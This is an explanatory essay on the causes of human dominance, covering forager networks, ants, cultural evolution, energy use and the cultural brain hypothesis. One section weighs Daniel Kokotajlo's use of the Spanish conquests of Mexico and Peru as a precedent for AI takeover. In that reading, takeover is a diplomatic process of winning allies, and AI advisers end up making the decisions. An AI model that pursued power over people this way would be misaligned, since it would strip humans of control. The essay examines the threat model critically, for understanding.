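Foragers maintain these links on purpose. Ju/'hoansi people in the Kalahari keep up to 15 gift partners each, some of them 100 miles away, and about 70% of their possessions come from these exchanges. The partners often live in different environments, so a family has somewhere to go when its own area has a bad year. Migliano and Vinicius add that Great Andamanese hosts often allowed a guest from another camp to adopt one of their children, which tied the two families for life.

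Nobody can be sure that people lived this way in the distant past, since today's foragers live alongside farmers and states, but some older evidence fits. Ancient DNA from Europe shows groups whose members were not closely related about 34,000 years ago, and the chemistry of ostrich-eggshell beads from about 33,000 years ago points to long-distance exchange in southern Africa.

Gift partnerships still depend on people knowing each other. Courts, money and property law let strangers deal with each other, because a buyer who has never met the seller can rely on someone else to enforce the bargain. Waring and colleagues estimate that the largest city had about 1,000 people when farming began, a million at the start of industry and 25 million today. But *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) argues that private property also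 brought inequality, which revived the competition that egalitarian foragers had kept down.

### Ants

Ants lived in huge organised societies long before people did. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, containing 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is more than the carbon in all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth of the carbon in all living people.

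Ants can have an elaborate division of labour. In a leafcutter colony, larger workers cut leaves and carry them home, smaller ones chew them into pulp, and the smallest tend a fungus that grows on the pulp and feeds the colony. Ants began farming fungus more than 50 million years before people planted wheat. Each worker responds to local cues, such as scent and how often it meets ants doing other jobs, so no ant has to understand the system.

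Cooperation also evolves more easily in ants. The workers in a colony are usually sisters, and most pass on their genes mainly by helping the queen reproduce. Even so, workers in many species destroy eggs laid by other workers, which serves roughly the same purpose as punishment among the Turkana.

Ants can learn, and in one species a worker that knows the way to food or a new nest leads another there, waiting when the follower falls behind. Some biologists count this as teaching. But the follower learns only a route, which is soon out of date. Ants improve their farming or building mainly through genetic change, so a leafcutter colony in a desert can't take up seed harvesting by watching neighbouring ants.

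Humans spread into almost every habitat on land as a single species within about 70,000 years, whereas ants are divided into more than 15,000 known species, many with their own inherited way of life. Ants also evolved slowly enough for prey and competitors to evolve defences. Pinker thinks humans escaped this arms race. Coordination without open-ended learning made ants abundant and important in most land ecosystems, but it didn't let any one species take over the habitats of the rest. Argentine ants did spread across several continents, but they travelled with human cargo.

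### Is coordination a product of culture?

People have to learn how to run a court or keep up a gift partnership, whereas ants inherit most of their coordination through their genes. Waring and colleagues therefore see human cooperation as largely a result of cultural evolution. The group techniques that let societies grow include rules, such as who gets water from an irrigation canal and when, and groups with good rules displace or absorb their neighbours. On this view, culture accumulates ways of coordinating just as it accumulates tools such as spears and boats.

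Migliano and Vinicius argue that lasting couples, food sharing and the freedom of both sexes to move weakened the dominance hierarchies of apes. Learners could then get close to skilled people and watch them for a long time. Chimpanzees can copy actions, and young ones have cradled rocks the way their mothers hold infants. But they often learn to make moss sponges for drinking by picking up used ones, without being near an expert. If this is right, better copying evolved because people already lived in tolerant groups.

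Tolerance between groups doesn't seem to be enough alone to start cumulative culture. Townsend and colleagues report that bonobos share food with members of other communities and have even adopted infants from them, yet they use fewer tools than chimpanzees.

The dates don't clearly favour social networks as the starting point either. By 600,000 years ago, some toolmaking was already too complex for one person to invent, while the early hints of regional networks that Migliano and Vinicius describe go back only about 320,000 years. They find no sign of such networks in *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that got its stone locally. Cooperation within a camp could be much older than these networks, since it leaves few traces.

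Townsend and colleagues favour a feedback loop in which cooperation and culture each made the other more useful. This is the most plausible account of the early stages, but also the hardest to disprove. The case for culture is much stronger for the last 10,000 years. Cities and states appeared in several parts of the world long after modern brains did, and people can adopt a new legal system within a generation. So the basic willingness to cooperate is probably a cause of human dominance partly separate from culture, while the institutions that organise millions of people are products of culture.

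### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish invasions of Mexico and Peru are a useful test of these causes because both sides were human, so a difference in biology can't explain why a few hundred newcomers ended up in charge. Both sides also had cities, armies and taxes.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). The Aztec emperor Moctezuma let them into his capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and gave orders through him, until an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses on 30 June 1520. Cortés took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The city surrendered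 on 13 August 1521 after a 75-day siege (Origins, *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*).

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Spaniards ruled through Atahualpa for months, executed him in 1533 and then ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital, Cuzco. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

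#### Allies

The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that fewer than 1% of the attackers at Tenochtitlan were Spanish. Many of the others were subjects of the Aztec Empire. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of the local attackers went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. Evidently they were deciding for themselves whether the war was worth fighting.

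The Spaniards had Indigenous allies in other conquests too. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and reports that thousands of Cañari warriors fought beside the Spaniards in the northern Andes. In the conquest of Guatemala, warriors from central Mexico far outnumbered the Spaniards.

A thousand Spaniards could not have blockaded Tenochtitlan, a city of 200,000, by themselves, so they probably needed their allies. But the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking the city, so the Spaniards must have contributed something that local armies lacked.

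#### Disease

Smallpox reached central Mexico in April or May 1520, months after Cortés had seized Moctezuma, so it can't explain that first success, but it probably helped him conquer the Aztecs later. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) describes how the disease killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of 80 days. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of the subject towns, and Cortés won them over one at a time.

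The disease also killed allies of Cortés, including the Tlaxcalan leader Maxixcatzin, who had persuaded his people to stay loyal after the Spanish retreat. Cortés gained from some of these deaths because, by his own account, local rulers asked him to name successors to the dead. McCaa rejects claims that the epidemic was mild and that it killed half the population, but he thinks the death rate was several times higher than in Europe. He attributes this partly to whole households falling ill at once, which left nobody to bring them food or water.

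The evidence from Peru is weaker. The emperor Huayna Capac died of an unidentified illness in about 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Their deaths led to the civil war. Many historians blame smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. In July 2026 geneticists reported the first smallpox DNA from an Inca-period cemetery, in two of 13 people buried in northern Chile (CIDRAP, *Telltale DNA*). But material from the site dates from between 1320 and 1680, so these two people may have died long after Pizarro arrived. A report from the Inter-American Institute argues that Huayna Capac had bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If so, Europeans didn't cause the civil war, and Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did.

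#### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo later checked his claims against William Prescott's nineteenth-century history and posted the results in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. The small warships the Spaniards built for the lake around Tenochtitlan may also have been necessary. Better equipment mainly kept a small force alive long enough to find allies, and it did not make the Spaniards invincible. Many gave up metal armour for Aztec padded cloth, and the Incas captured horses and forced prisoners to make gunpowder.

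Experience was probably as important, especially in Peru. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for nearly 30 years, and Pizarro talked to Cortés before he set out. The Incas, on Kokotajlo's reading, had heard nothing about the Aztecs. They let Pizarro pass their forts, and Atahualpa's attendants came to the meeting unarmed. The difference came from the Spaniards' shared knowledge of how such encounters went, which the Incas had no access to, rather than from intelligence.

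#### Capturing the leader

Strong central coordination can also be a weakness, because a chain of command that lets one person direct millions is useful to whoever controls that person. The Spaniards took emperors hostage in Mexico and Peru, but this worked only while people kept obeying the captive. In Mexico, people stopped obeying after some months, chose a new ruler and drove the Spaniards out. In Peru, Atahualpa's generals held back for fear of getting him killed, and his orders still had authority across the empire. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

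### A precedent for AI takeover?

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' victories show that a small force can win with moderately better technology and cunning, even if it knows little about its opponents and quarrels among itself. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo uses these conquests to challenge the common assumption that an AI system that starts out in one laboratory could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

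Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers, some of his enemies had more cannons, and no epidemic helped him.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". An invader wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next. People join partly because they expect others to join. This suggests that an AI takeover could look like a contest between groups of people, in which the group with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up making the decisions.

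Historians object to the question behind this argument. Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards beat huge empires, because the winning side wasn't small. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. The familiar story also comes largely from the conquistadors, who had reasons to exaggerate. Cortés had disobeyed his orders and, as McCaa points out, was writing to the Spanish king to justify himself. Prescott's history, which Kokotajlo checked first, belongs to the tradition that Dyck wants historians to abandon. Restall may overstate how many people still believe the old version, since a Times Higher Education review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), accused him of sometimes attacking straw men.

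Kokotajlo had emphasised local allies from the start, so that objection doesn't refute his argument. But it does make "a small force conquered an empire" a poor summary. It also means Spanish cunning explains less of the outcome, because many local leaders sought out the Spaniards for their own purposes.

His claim that the invaders had little support from home is weaker than it looks. Cortés landed with 500 men, lost many of them and still had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege, so at least half must have arrived later. They brought horses and weapons from a society that could keep sending more.

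The three conquests also don't show how likely such takeovers are, only that they can happen. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas and starved, and one reader replied that the Portuguese held only scattered ports and achieved little in China or Japan. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such takeovers might require a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. It was a reasonable concession, at least for the Americas, since Cortés took Tenochtitlan during an epidemic and Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war.

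Restall and Kokotajlo also disagree about when the conquest was over. Restall dates the conquest period in Mexico to 1517–1547, because fighting went on for another 26 years after Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo answers that what matters is when the losers no longer had a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences came decades later. That is a better test for loss of control, but the date is hard to identify even in hindsight. In August 1521 the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours vastly outnumbered the thousand Spaniards in Mexico and could probably have driven them out. They had little obvious reason to try, because the Spaniards had just helped them destroy their main enemy.

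## Tools and energy: what accumulated equipment adds

Accumulated tools, the last of the five ingredients, include the horses and steel that the Spaniards brought to Mexico and Peru, as well as cleared fields, herds, factories and power grids.

### Knowledge and equipment

Equipment is different from the knowledge of how to make it. If a village burns down, a blacksmith who escapes still knows how to make an axe, but has no forge, iron or axe. *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024) similarly distinguishes socially transmitted information from the technology people build. It counts living things as technology too, so an ox belongs with the plough it pulls. *The Anthropocene condition* (Ellis, 2024) separates cultural, ecological and material inheritance. A farmer's daughter might inherit her parents' advice, a drained field and a plough.

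A plough can work only one field at a time, while many people can use the same advice at once. Ploughs also wear out, and enemies can steal them. But equipment can let people benefit from knowledge they don't have. For example, anyone who plants maize gains from thousands of years of selective breeding without needing to know how to repeat it.

### Fire, weapons, farms and coal

In a 2014 paper in The Anthropocene Review, Marina Fischer-Kowalski, Fridolin Krausmann and Irene Pallua estimated how much energy people used at each stage of history, counting food, firewood, animal feed and fuel. A gigajoule (GJ) is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol.

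| Way of life | Energy per person per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 11 GJ | 350 watts |
| Farming | about 45 GJ | 1,400 watts |
| Industrial core countries, 1900 | about 130 GJ | 4,100 watts |
| Industrial core countries, 1980 | about 330 GJ | 10,500 watts |

The foraging and farming figures are rough, since good data go back only two or three centuries. The last row is consistent with *The Macroecology of Sustainability*, which reports a rise from about 120 watts, the power a human body uses, to over 10,000 watts.

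Foragers already used most of their energy outside their bodies. Of the roughly 11 GJ used per person per year, food supplied 3 to 4 and firewood the other 7. Cooking made more plants edible, destroyed some poisons and saved energy in digestion, so people could live on less food from a smaller territory. It also saved time. In 2011 Chris Organ and colleagues estimated that people spend about 5% of the day eating, while an ape of human size would spend 48%. Some foragers also used fire to drive herds over cliffs, which could kill far more animals than they could eat.

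Projectile weapons let hunters kill large animals from a safer distance. In 1993, Steven Churchill reviewed accounts of recent hunters and found that they used hand-thrown spears at about 8 metres, bows at about 26 and spear-throwers at about 40. Later tests with trained javelin throwers suggest that a hand-thrown spear can hit a target at up to 20 metres, so the gap between hand-thrown spears and the other two weapons may be smaller.

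Better weapons didn't necessarily support more people. Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues repeat the historian Rolf Peter Sieferle's argument that improved hunting gear tends to be self-defeating, because hunters use up their prey faster and have to move on sooner. If hunters did cause the large-animal extinctions, this would help explain how they did so much damage while remaining so few.

Farming removed that limit by replacing wild plants with ones people could eat. Krausmann (2013), in *The Social Metabolism of European Industrialization*, puts the long-run yield of temperate farmland at up to 20 to 40 GJ per hectare, counting fodder and wood as well as food. A person using 45 GJ would therefore need one or two hectares, while foragers often needed several square kilometres each.

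Energy use per person rose much less than the population did. Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues assume that early farmers used only about 50% more than foragers. The figure then rose to about 75 GJ by the year 1000, as herds grew, and later fell to 45 or 50 GJ as the population outgrew the herds. They based this path on European trends, so it may not fit the rest of the world. Still, the general pattern is plausible because farmers needed many workers and could feed small children on porridge and milk, so most of the extra food went to supporting a larger population, as Malthus assumed.

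Fossil fuels let people use more energy without using more land. At yields of 20 to 40 GJ per hectare, a person using 330 GJ would need 8 to 16 hectares, but there are only about 1.6 hectares of ice-free land per person. Coal supplied 3% of Britain's energy in 1550 and about 20% by the early eighteenth century, before steam engines were in wide use. People burned it at home once builders had added brick chimneys and iron stoves that kept the smoke out of the room. Steam engines then pumped water out of the mines, which let miners dig deeper for more coal.

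From the year 1 to 1500, total human energy use rose almost fivefold, with population growth and higher use per person contributing about equally. After 1500, higher use per person roughly tripled the effect of population growth. *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size* finds that energy supply also grew faster than population in several early industrial countries and in the world as a whole. Population growth is therefore a poor measure of how much more people could do.

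### A trillion tonnes of objects

Foragers owned little more than they could carry. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates the weight of all the solid objects people have made and still use. In 1900 it was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of the dry weight of all living things. It has recently doubled about every 20 years, and in 2020, give or take six years, it equalled the dry weight of all living things at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. That is about 140 tonnes per person, up from roughly 22 in 1900. People now add 30 billion tonnes a year, or about 74 kilograms per person every week.

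Buildings and infrastructure outweigh all trees and shrubs, and the plastic people have produced weighs twice as much as all animals. But weight is a poor guide to power, because most human-made mass is concrete and gravel, and a patio can weigh more than a nuclear warhead. Elhacham and colleagues count crops and livestock as living things, so their total for human-made mass leaves out much of what farmers have built up over 10,000 years.

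### Are tools the direct cause?

One could argue that tools are the direct cause of human dominance, and that intelligence, culture, coordination and numbers matter only because they help people make or use tools. People cleared forests with axes and fire, not with ideas alone, and they nearly wiped out the bison with rifles.

The claim that accumulated equipment explains human dominance is partly true by definition, because farmland and livestock are equipment and also two of the usual measures of dominance. Extinctions are a fairer test, and equipment explains their immediate cause well. Even a large, well-organised group would struggle to kill a mammoth with bare hands. The claim explains much less about why humans developed weapons such as spears when other predators didn't.

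People also have to agree on how to use tools, and they often do so late. Waring and colleagues expect tools for extracting resources to come before rules for managing those resources, as when countries agreed on whaling limits after whaling ships had reduced the number of whales. If that order is typical, new equipment can change the world before anyone has learned to control its use.

Energy use and organisation also increase together in modern countries. Fix (2019), in *Energy, hierarchy and the origin of inequality*, found that firms are larger in countries where people use more energy. This is only a correlation. Cheap energy may allow large firms to form, but building power stations may also require large firms. Ellis describes a loop in which farmers produce a surplus that feeds rulers and craftspeople, who then demand more intensive farming. In such a loop, tools are as much a result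 of the other ingredients as a cause of dominance.

Cases where people had equipment without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the equipment, are more informative.

### Machines without know-how

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build 156 large industrial projects. It supplied modern machinery, and Soviet experts trained Chinese engineers, production supervisors and technicians. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed steel plants over more than four decades to see what each kind of help achieved. Some plants received the machines but not the training, partly because of chance delays and partly because the alliance ended unexpectedly.

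According to the 2022 version of *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, plants that received both machines and training did much better, and the advantage lasted. Machines alone helped only briefly. This is unusually good evidence because chance helped decide which plants got the training, so they weren't just the ones officials thought most promising. However, it comes from one industry in a planned economy. Chinese workers also knew enough to run the machines at first, so the plants without training lacked only specialist knowledge.

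Hospitals in poor countries have a similar problem with donated and imported equipment. In 2010 the engineer Robert Malkin and a colleague studied repair requests from 60 hospitals in 11 countries. Engineers and engineering students got 72% of the broken machines working again without imported spare parts. Most of the repairs took only basic skills that the hospitals had lacked, such as fixing a power supply or clearing a pipe. A quarter of the repairs only required installing the machine properly or showing staff how to use it.

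Governments that import technology often seem to understand this. Twenty years before the Soviet Union trained Chinese steelworkers, it was itself learning from abroad. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* describes how it bought foreign technology and also recruited more than 5,000 North American specialists for its wood industry.

### Knowledge without machines

Knowledge can also be useless for years if people lack the equipment to apply it. Physicists in several countries knew by early 1939 that uranium atoms could be split. The United States did not have a bomb until 1945, after spending about two billion dollars and employing some 130,000 workers. More than 80% of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the weapons. Other countries could have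 worked out much of the physics, but few could have built those factories during a war.

A country that has lost equipment can recover quickly. John Stuart Mill noticed this in the nineteenth century and explained that most equipment wears out within a few years, so war only makes people replace it sooner, as long as they survive and have enough to eat. The recoveries after the Second World War fit this explanation. Bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, but Japan's output was back to its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. West Germany's output recovered a few years earlier.

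The German case is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the equipment had survived. The historian Werner Abelshauser estimates that West German industry had about a fifth more buildings and machinery in 1945 than in 1936. Both countries also received American aid and could buy from places that had not been bombed.

Fabian Waldinger made a more direct comparison in 2016, using science departments at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed many of the departments' scientists starting in 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed many of the departments' buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's research output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Bombed departments recovered fully, but the effects of the dismissals were still visible in 1980. Science probably depends on individual experts more than steelmaking does, so the ratio wouldn't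 be the same in every field.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland had a similar experience. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows. The group regained these skills only in the 1860s, when Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them.

These cases suggest that knowledge is harder to replace than equipment when other people can still supply materials and machines. Lacking equipment mainly causes delay, but a rival who already has factories may win before anyone else can build them. There is no modern example of people having to rebuild after losing their equipment everywhere at once. That would be much harder, because making a precise machine usually takes other precise machines.

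### Dependence on supply chains

A forager band could replace nearly everything it owned using local materials and what its members knew or could learn from neighbouring camps, but no small group can do that with modern equipment. The British designer Thomas Thwaites took apart an electric toaster that had cost about £4 and found more than 400 parts, then tried to build his own from raw materials. His toaster took nine months to make, cost about £1,200, and failed within seconds of being plugged in. He still relied on modern industry, because he had to use a microwave oven to smelt the iron.

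Food now depends on industry as well. Krausmann reports that Austrian farms in the nineteenth century produced 5 to 10 joules of output for every joule people put in. By the 1970s they produced less than one, mainly because machines and fertiliser took so much fossil energy. Yields in Europe tripled in the two decades after the Second World War, while the number of farm workers fell by more than 80%. Draft animals disappeared in about the same period. A modern farm that runs out of diesel can't simply go back to horses, because there are too few horses and few people know how to work with them.

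Some steps in the most advanced industries depend on a single supplier. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, and it relies on about 5,000 suppliers of its own. AI systems run on those chips, so they depend on the same supply chain.

Large countries can replace some of what they lose. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, Germany made nitrogen compounds from the air for explosives and fertiliser. But Germany had more than 60 million people and one of the world's best chemical industries. A few thousand people who seized a modern factory would have its full capacity at first, but would lose some of it each time a part broke that they couldn't make or buy.

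## Which ingredient explains most, and how they depend on each other

The ingredients of human dominance depend on each other. A captured factory, for example, is of little use to people who can't supply it. This makes it hard to say which ingredient explains most, and the answer also depends on what is being compared. Every forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one forest burned and its neighbour didn't, because both had plenty. Intelligence could likewise be essential to human dominance and still explain very little about why people are so much more powerful now than 100,000 years ago.

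### Three comparisons

The table below gives a judgement of how much each ingredient contributes to three differences in power, with the confidence in that judgement in brackets. Confidence is high where several kinds of evidence agree, medium where a rival explanation is still plausible, and low where the evidence comes from a few cases.

| Ingredient | Humans and chimpanzees | People today and 100,000 years ago | Conquering and conquered societies |
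|---|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Large (medium) | Small (medium) | No sign of a difference (high) |
| Cumulative culture | Large (high) | Large (high) | Moderate (low) |
| Social coordination | Large (medium) | Large (high) | Large (medium) |
| Numbers | Small for population, moderate for contact (medium) | Large (medium) | Large, but only with allies (medium) |
| Accumulated tools | Large (high) | Large (high) | Moderate (medium) |

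Chimpanzees differ from people in every row, so this comparison is the worst of the three at separating causes. Confidence about intelligence is only medium because toddlers and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks in Herrmann and colleagues' tests, and the older children who pull ahead have had years of teaching. Chimpanzees mostly lack cumulative culture, though they do have culture in the broad sense. Researchers have studied them in more than 200 places, and *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* describes their traditions as unusually rich and varied. Population size matters little here because humans were already spreading across the world when they numbered two million or fewer.

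Over the last 100,000 years, the human brain has changed less than knowledge, institutions, population and equipment, which all grew enormously. If anything, the brain has shrunk over the last 10,000 to 20,000 years, though bodies have become smaller too. Comparing people then and now therefore helps rule out brain size, but it does little to rank the other four because all of them grew. Changes in the brain's wiring could still account for something, so confidence is medium.

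The conquest column relies mostly on Mexico and Peru, where disease, which isn't one of the five ingredients, also helped the invaders. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues summarise a broader argument by Lenton and Scheffer that some societies spread because they had features that reinforced their own growth, such as fire, farming, states, specialised labour and industrial investment. That list fits the table, since it mixes coordination with techniques and equipment. But successful societies usually had several of these features at once, so the list can't show which mattered most.

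### The cultural brain hypothesis

The table treats intelligence and culture as separate causes, but culture may be the reason humans have such large brains. Brain size in the human lineage has more than tripled over the last few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explains this growth as a feedback loop. When a group knows more, its young have more to learn, so natural selection favours larger brains. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which helps the group support more members, and a larger group gives each learner more people to copy. The period of learning before adulthood gets longer, and the next generation has even more to learn.

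The hypothesis makes three assumptions:

1. Larger brains are costly. They need more food, take longer to develop and make birth harder.
2. Larger brains can hold more useful knowledge.
3. Useful knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring, whether it learned from others or worked things out alone.

Muthukrishna and colleagues turned these assumptions into a simulation. In each generation, an individual's chance of dying before it reproduces is:

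chance of dying = (*b*²/10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

Here *b* is brain size, *a* is knowledge, which can't exceed *b*, and λ is how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying. Filling that brain cuts the risk to 9% if λ is 1. But an individual with a full brain of size 25 has only a 2% risk, so under this formula a larger brain never improves survival. Larger brains can spread only because individuals who know more have more offspring, or because groups that know more can support more members.

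The main runs started with 50 groups of ten individuals, all of whom learned alone, and lasted 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years of human evolution. In most of them, individuals went on learning mainly by themselves. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual had less than a 0.1% chance of working out alone what an average member of its group knew. Four conditions made this take-off more likely:

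1. Copying had to be very accurate. In extra runs where everyone started out copying others, social learning and large brains evolved under many conditions once learners kept more than 85% of what they copied. When everyone started out learning alone, the threshold was close to 100%.
2. Ancestors had to be fairly good at learning alone, so that they knew something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless.
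3. Knowledge had to pay off well enough in the local environment to cover the cost of a large brain.
4. Individuals who knew more had to have slightly more offspring than others. With no such advantage, selection was too weak. With a large one, populations tended to fill up with big-brained individuals who learned alone, and these populations often died out.

Such narrow conditions would explain why cumulative culture is so rare even though many animals learn from each other. The threshold of nearly 100% is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately handicapped social learners by giving some of them fewer chances to learn. More seriously, they fixed the accuracy of copying instead of letting it evolve, so the simulation shows what accurate copying could lead to but not how it began.

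#### Evidence and rival explanations

The simulation predicts a stronger correlation between brain size and group size in species that mostly learn from others (0.72) than in species that mostly learn alone (0.42). The correlation in real primates is between 0.48 and 0.61, and researchers haven't found the same relationship in most other animals. That is encouraging, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that such correlations can't show what caused what. Brains that grew for another reason might also let animals live in larger groups.

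The hypothesis also allows for large brains in animals that learn alone. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* tested this prediction on octopuses and their relatives, and its results support it.

Among theories that involve a feedback loop, *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* identifies one main rival to cultural learning, the theory that human brains grew because people had to keep outwitting each other. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) argues against this theory using evidence from children, who could use their understanding of other minds either to learn from a partner or to manipulate them. They used it to learn, even when this put them at a disadvantage. But children today are an imperfect guide to early humans, and both pressures could have acted at once. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov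 and Markov, 2020) found in a simulation that brains and culture could drive each other's growth, and that this was more likely when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose a different mechanism. Their model follows females from birth and divides their energy among the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Human-sized brains evolve when individuals face many challenges alone, such as finding food, and when even people who are already skilled keep benefiting from learning. The researchers interpret this continued benefit as a sign of cumulative culture. The model best matches *Homo sapiens* when people face 60% of their challenges alone, 30% with a partner and 10% against another group. Cooperation makes brains smaller in this model because individuals can rely on a partner's skills.

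In their model, large brains evolve because the mutations that enlarge them also tend to increase fertility. Natural selection never favours large brains directly. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same chance of surviving, however skilled they are. Under that assumption, a hunter who knows how to avoid a charging mammoth is no safer than one who doesn't. Both models still need something like cumulative culture to produce a human-sized brain, so intelligence and culture probably aren't competing explanations.

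The dating of stone tools is a problem for the stronger versions of this idea. Henrich argues that cumulative culture began well over a million years ago and drove the growth of the brain over the last two million years, but stone tools show clear accumulation only by about 600,000 years ago. If cumulative culture began that late, something else caused the earlier growth. Muthukrishna and colleagues allow for this and suggest that individual learning, outwitting rivals or coordinating large groups may have enlarged brains first.

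### Two models of intelligence and culture

The cultural brain simulation treats knowledge as a single quantity, so it can't show how people come up with particular ideas. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) studies this with a game in which players combine items, such as a stone and a branch, to make new ones. Players can combine ten items, up to three at a time, in 285 ways, and most combinations produce nothing. Semantic knowledge, which means knowing what things are like and what people use them for, narrows the search. For example, someone who has painted a log red will probably think of trying blue paint.

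Yaman and colleagues first simulated populations of 100 players. Some populations could copy recipes from their most successful player, some could learn which items had similar uses, and some could do both or neither. Each ability alone helped about equally, but progress then levelled off. Populations with both abilities discovered about twice as many items as those that could only copy. Copying gave players more successful recipes to learn from, which made them better at guessing what to try next.

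Next, 1,243 people played the game, either alone or in groups of six. Some saw pictures of real objects, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. Groups with pictures discovered more, especially if their members copied each other often. Groups with symbols discovered no more items than computer players that combined items at random, even though their members could also copy each other.

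Semantic knowledge should be counted separately from individual intelligence, because people learn much of it from others. There is no reason to think that the players who saw symbols were less intelligent, but they couldn't use what they already knew about stones and branches. This suggests that a good mind needs knowledge to work with, as the stranded explorers also found. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the recipes make sense to anyone familiar with the real objects. With much more time, players might also have worked out which symbols behaved alike.

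Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, asked how capable individuals have to be before learning from others is worthwhile. In the simulation, foragers had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The mushrooms had between two and six yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap had spots, and a hidden rule determined which were safe. A forager's capacity was the average number of features it noticed at a time. At first, all the foragers learned only from what they ate, but mutations could produce some that also learned from a randomly chosen neighbour.

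Social learning spread most among foragers with intermediate capacity. Foragers who noticed very little had neighbours too unreliable to be worth following, while those who noticed almost everything could solve the problem alone. In the simplest environments, low-capacity foragers could do worse by listening to others, because one wrong cue affected their later choices too.

This matches the second take-off condition in the cultural brain simulation, where ancestors had to be good at learning alone but not too good. Humans seem to be an exception because they are very capable but still learn most things from others. Taylor-Davies suggests that culture keeps making the human world more complicated, so even a large brain is only moderately capable relative to that world. This is plausible but makes the theory hard to disprove unless someone can separately measure the complexity of a species'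 world. The model also leaves out accumulation, because newborns inherit no knowledge and the mushrooms never change. It is therefore better evidence about how social learning starts than about how far it can go.

Taylor-Davies also found that less capable foragers did best by copying the fittest individual, while more capable ones did best by following the majority. If human ancestors made the same switch, larger populations would have helped them less, because the advantage of a larger population in Henrich's 2004 model comes from copying the most skilled person. But the foragers had only two possible answers for each mushroom, so once most of them were right, an expert had little to add. The result may not hold for skills like boat-building, where an expert has much more to teach than the average builder.

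### What happens without each ingredient

Without enough individual intelligence, people couldn't absorb the knowledge around them. Apes raised by people are surrounded by human culture but pick up only a little of it. But once a society has many capable people, it doesn't depend much on any one of them. Henrich notes that several people independently came up with calculus, the telephone, radio and the theory of natural selection. Without Darwin, biologists would still have had Alfred Russel Wallace's version. These cases don't show that intelligence was replaceable, because the people who could have replaced each inventor were also very able.

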